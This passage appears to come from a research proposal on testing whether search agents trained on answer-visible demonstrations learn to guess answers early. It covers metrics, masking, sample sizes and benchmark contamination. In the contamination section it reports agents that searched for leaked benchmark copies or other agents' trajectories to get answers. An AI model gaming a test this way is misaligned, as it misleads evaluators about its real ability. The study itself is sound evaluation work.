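Matching can also make the last two sets identical. This happens if the pipeline makes one trajectory per question and the builder keeps only questions whose trajectory passed the judge. The pipeline therefore has to make several trajectories per question, so that one set can take a trajectory that passed and the other can take one at random. If the judge rejects 20% of trajectories, only about a fifth of the second set will be rejected ones, so any effect will be small. An additional set made entirely of rejected trajectories would give a clearer result.

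Answer-visible demonstrations will probably be shorter, so sets with the same number of trajectories will contain different numbers of tokens. The builder can repeat the shorter sets until every student has trained on the same number of tokens, then run a second comparison on questions whose trajectories have similar lengths in all five sets. If a difference disappears in the second comparison, length probably explains it.

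The builder tests the untrained base model, then each student after SFT and again after identical RL. RL can easily hide a difference between students. In *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026), an SFT model scored 55.5% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. One RL method lowered the score to 47.0% and another raised it to 61.6%. RL also took about 1,536 GPU-hours, compared with 240 for SFT, so a builder with limited compute could start with the blind and answer-visible students.

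The base model has to be good enough for the test. In *CAFE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model got 4.4% of BrowseComp-Plus answers exactly right before training, 5.3% after SFT and 6.8% after RL. Students that score this low would look much the same whatever they had learned. HotpotQA and MuSiQue suit small models better.

### Measuring how the agent searches

The simplest measure is the average number of searches per question, calculated separately for questions with one, two, three and four hops. An agent that finds each bridge entity before using it should search more as the hops increase, while one that guesses may use one or two searches regardless of the number of hops. The average should include failed attempts. Another useful measure is how often the agent searches again after its first search returns nothing useful.

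The builder can find names that come too early with the same kind of text search used for demonstrations, but the search has to cover every name, not just those on the route to the answer. The builder then measures the share of questions with at least one early name. Early names in the reasoning need to be counted separately from those in search terms, because "perhaps this is The Oberoi Group" is a reasonable guess, while a first search for the company acts on that guess.

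The share of early names that are wrong is especially useful, because a model that remembers the company will usually be right, while a student that has only learned to name companies early will often be wrong.

A final answer is unsupported if no result in the attempt states or clearly implies it, even if the answer is correct. A judge model can decide this from the question, the answer and the results, without knowing which student made the attempt. Someone should check perhaps 100 of its verdicts by hand.

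To test whether the agent relies on what it finds, the builder can mask each question's supporting documents by removing them from the corpus, then run the agent again. If accuracy falls from 50% to 10%, the agent has lost 80% of its score. If it falls only to 30%, the agent has lost 40%, and many of its correct answers must come from memory or other pages.

BrowseComp-Plus suits this test because annotators labelled the evidence for each of its 830 questions, an average of 6.1 documents per question. Deleting only the documents that contain the answer as text could miss some of the evidence. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how many publications an author has, where the evidence is a list that may never state the number. The labelled documents are nearly always sufficient to answer the question. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when it was given all of these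 documents, and 14.6% when it had to find them by keyword search.

The masked questions can also be used to test whether an agent declines to answer when the evidence is missing. The instructions have to allow refusals, and the builder should count them on the unmasked questions too, since an agent that always declines would look perfect on the masked ones. Refusals will probably be rare in every student, because all the demonstrations end in an answer and the reward that Salemi and colleagues use gives a refusal zero, the same as a wrong guess. A low refusal rate after RL is therefore weak evidence that answer access did harm, unless the rate differs between students.

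### Trajectory signatures and hint-free questions

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, define three more measures, which they call trajectory signatures. All three cover only successful attempts:

- Solving cost is the average number of searches.
- Answer hit time is the first step at which the gold answer appears, averaged over attempts. For each attempt it is $T_{\text{hit}} = \min(T_{\text{tool}}, T_{\text{model}})$, where $T_{\text{tool}}$ is the first step whose result contains the answer and $T_{\text{model}}$ is the first step at which the agent writes it.
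- Prior-shortcut rate is the share of attempts with $T_{\text{model}} < T_{\text{tool}}$, meaning that the agent named the answer before any result did.

A clean attempt at the Oberoi question has a solving cost of 2 and an answer hit time of 2. If the agent writes "probably Delhi" before its first search, the hit time is below 2 and the attempt counts as a shortcut. To calculate hit times reliably, the builder should give every message its own number, in order. If a search and its result share a number, an answer the agent put in its own query can look as if it came from the result.

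Deng and colleagues used the signatures to compare sets of questions, running the same agent on each set. Questions from OpenSeeker, an open training set, had a solving cost of 84.7 but an answer hit time of 9.3, so most of the searching came after the answer appeared. The same gap would reveal a student that had learned to run unnecessary searches at the end, like those in some of the Tutor's demonstrations.

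The timing may also matter for training. Deng and colleagues trained students on two sets of 12,000 examples, both with a solving cost of about 140. Students scored 49.5% on BrowseComp when trained on the set where the answer first appeared at step 22 on average, and 52.9% when trained on the set where it first appeared at step 47. The sets contained different questions, so this wasn't a test of answer access, but the result suggests that matching trajectories by length alone isn't enough.

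The signatures exclude failed attempts, so the builder should compare two students only on questions both solved. The prior-shortcut rate covers only the final answer, so it would miss an early mention of The Oberoi Group.

Most benchmark questions also describe part of the route to the answer. *Demystifying deep search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes WebDetective, a benchmark with 200 "hint-free" questions that describe none of it. One asks who Kane Cornes's father is. The reference route goes from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, then to her husband, Graham Cornes. The benchmark uses a masked copy of Wikipedia in which each person can be found only from the previous person's page.

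WebDetective's Search Score starts with the share of questions for which the agent had every necessary fact, either from a page it visited or from memory when asked directly. It also counts questions the agent answered correctly without every fact, provided it searched and took no more steps than the reference route. Both parts give credit for memory, which is fair when judging an assistant, but a test for distortion should also report the share of facts that came from pages alone.

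The Good Refusal score combines recall and precision in the same way as $F_1$. Recall is the share of questions with missing facts on which the agent declined to answer, and precision is the share of its refusals that were justified. Suppose facts are missing for 60 of the 200 questions and the agent declines 20 times, 12 of them on those 60 questions. Recall is 20%, precision is 60%, and the score is 30%.

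The 2025 models that Song and colleagues tested mostly did badly on refusals. GPT-5 scored 8.9% and the best model 54.0%. Some models also stopped searching too soon, for example by finding Chad and then refusing to open his page. Ordinary models can therefore show the same faults as a distorted student, so evidence of distortion has to come from comparing students.

### How many questions the test needs

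Suppose the blind student gives unsupported answers to 20% of questions and the answer-visible student to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each student has to answer about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3475}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}090$$

questions. Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

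Bamboogle's 125 questions would give only about a 16% chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, the answer-visible student's rate would have to be about 36%. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), which studies agents that search a corpus directly with terminal tools, used samples of 50 questions from most of its datasets. With 50 questions, the rate would have to be about 45% for the same chance of detection. WebDetective has 200 questions, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of 6.9 points either way, so it can also detect only large effects.

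The formula assumes that the two students answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, a paired test can use fewer. For example, about 470 questions would be enough if only the answer-visible student's answer was unsupported on 10% of them and only the blind student's was on 5%. The 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus would be enough as long as the students differed in this way on no more than about 26% of them. HotpotQA and MuSiQue each have more than 2,000 validation questions, which meets the formula's stricter requirement.

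Comparing four students with the blind one raises the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by four would correct for this, but the test would then need about 1,550 questions instead of 1,090. The builder should also choose one main measure in advance, such as the rate of unsupported answers. More questions don't reduce the variation between training runs, so each set still needs several runs with different seeds.

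### When the agent finds the test's answers online

An agent with live web access may find a copy of the test instead of the evidence. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that three commercial search agents retrieved test data with the answers for about 3% of questions. The copies were on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

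Pang and colleagues found attempts to reach benchmark material in 2.1% to 11.2% of trajectories from five open models. For the most affected model, blocking access lowered accuracy on those questions from 91.6% to 46.5%, and overall accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%. In one case, an agent guessed that its question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, and found a record with the answer. Another agent read a different agent's published trajectory, which included the answer. A leaked answer doesn't always change the result, since the agent that searched for the exact wording had already found the answer in independent sources.

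An error of five points is as large as the difference in the sample-size example, and it may not affect all students equally. A student that searches longer has more chances to find a leaked answer. The leaked page then counts as support, so a guess can be mistaken for a finding. A leaked page can also end the search early, which makes a careful student look more like one that guesses.

A fixed corpus removes most of this risk. Agents tested on BrowseComp-Plus search only its 100,195 documents, so they can't find copies of the answers posted online later, and every student gets the same results for the same query. Chen and colleagues collected many of these documents with web searches based on the questions, so a builder should still scan them for the questions' wording. *CORE* (2026) uses two other fixed-corpus tests. One has 232 questions over Wikipedia. The other adapts BrowseComp-Plus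 questions to a collection of 553 million documents, and would help check whether a result holds at a larger scale.

A fixed corpus can't remove answers from a model's memory. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching, although a group of smaller open models averaged 1.5%. BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp, so the builder should first run the base model without search and separately analyse the questions it gets right.

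Restarts can also make the comparison unfair. Some evaluations let an agent that runs out of turns start over. Restarts raised the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp from 54.5% to 61.6%. Students that search for longer would run out of turns more often and get more attempts, so the builder should compare first attempts under the same turn limit.

### Which results would count for and against distortion

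The clearest evidence for distortion would be an answer-visible student that names more wrong entities early, gives more unsupported answers, and loses a smaller share of its accuracy under masking than the blind student. This would count even if both students had the same benchmark score. Other patterns would suggest different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The ban reduces early names but not unsupported answers | The ban changed the wording more than the search |
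| The Tutor-and-Planner student resembles the blind one only when the judge filters its data | The judge removes harmful leaks |
| All five students differ from the base model in the same way | SFT or the filter for correct answers caused the change, not answer access |
| The students differ after SFT but not after RL | RL corrects the habit, at least on questions like these |
| The answer-visible student searches less, but its answers are equally well supported | It searches more efficiently |

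A small test can miss distortion, so a statistically insignificant difference isn't evidence against it. With 1,090 questions per student and rates near 20%, the 95% interval extends about 3.4 percentage points either side of the measured difference. If the answer-visible student's rate of unsupported answers is at most 1.5 points higher, the interval excludes a five-point increase. The result should also hold for questions about obscure entities, which the base model can't recall.
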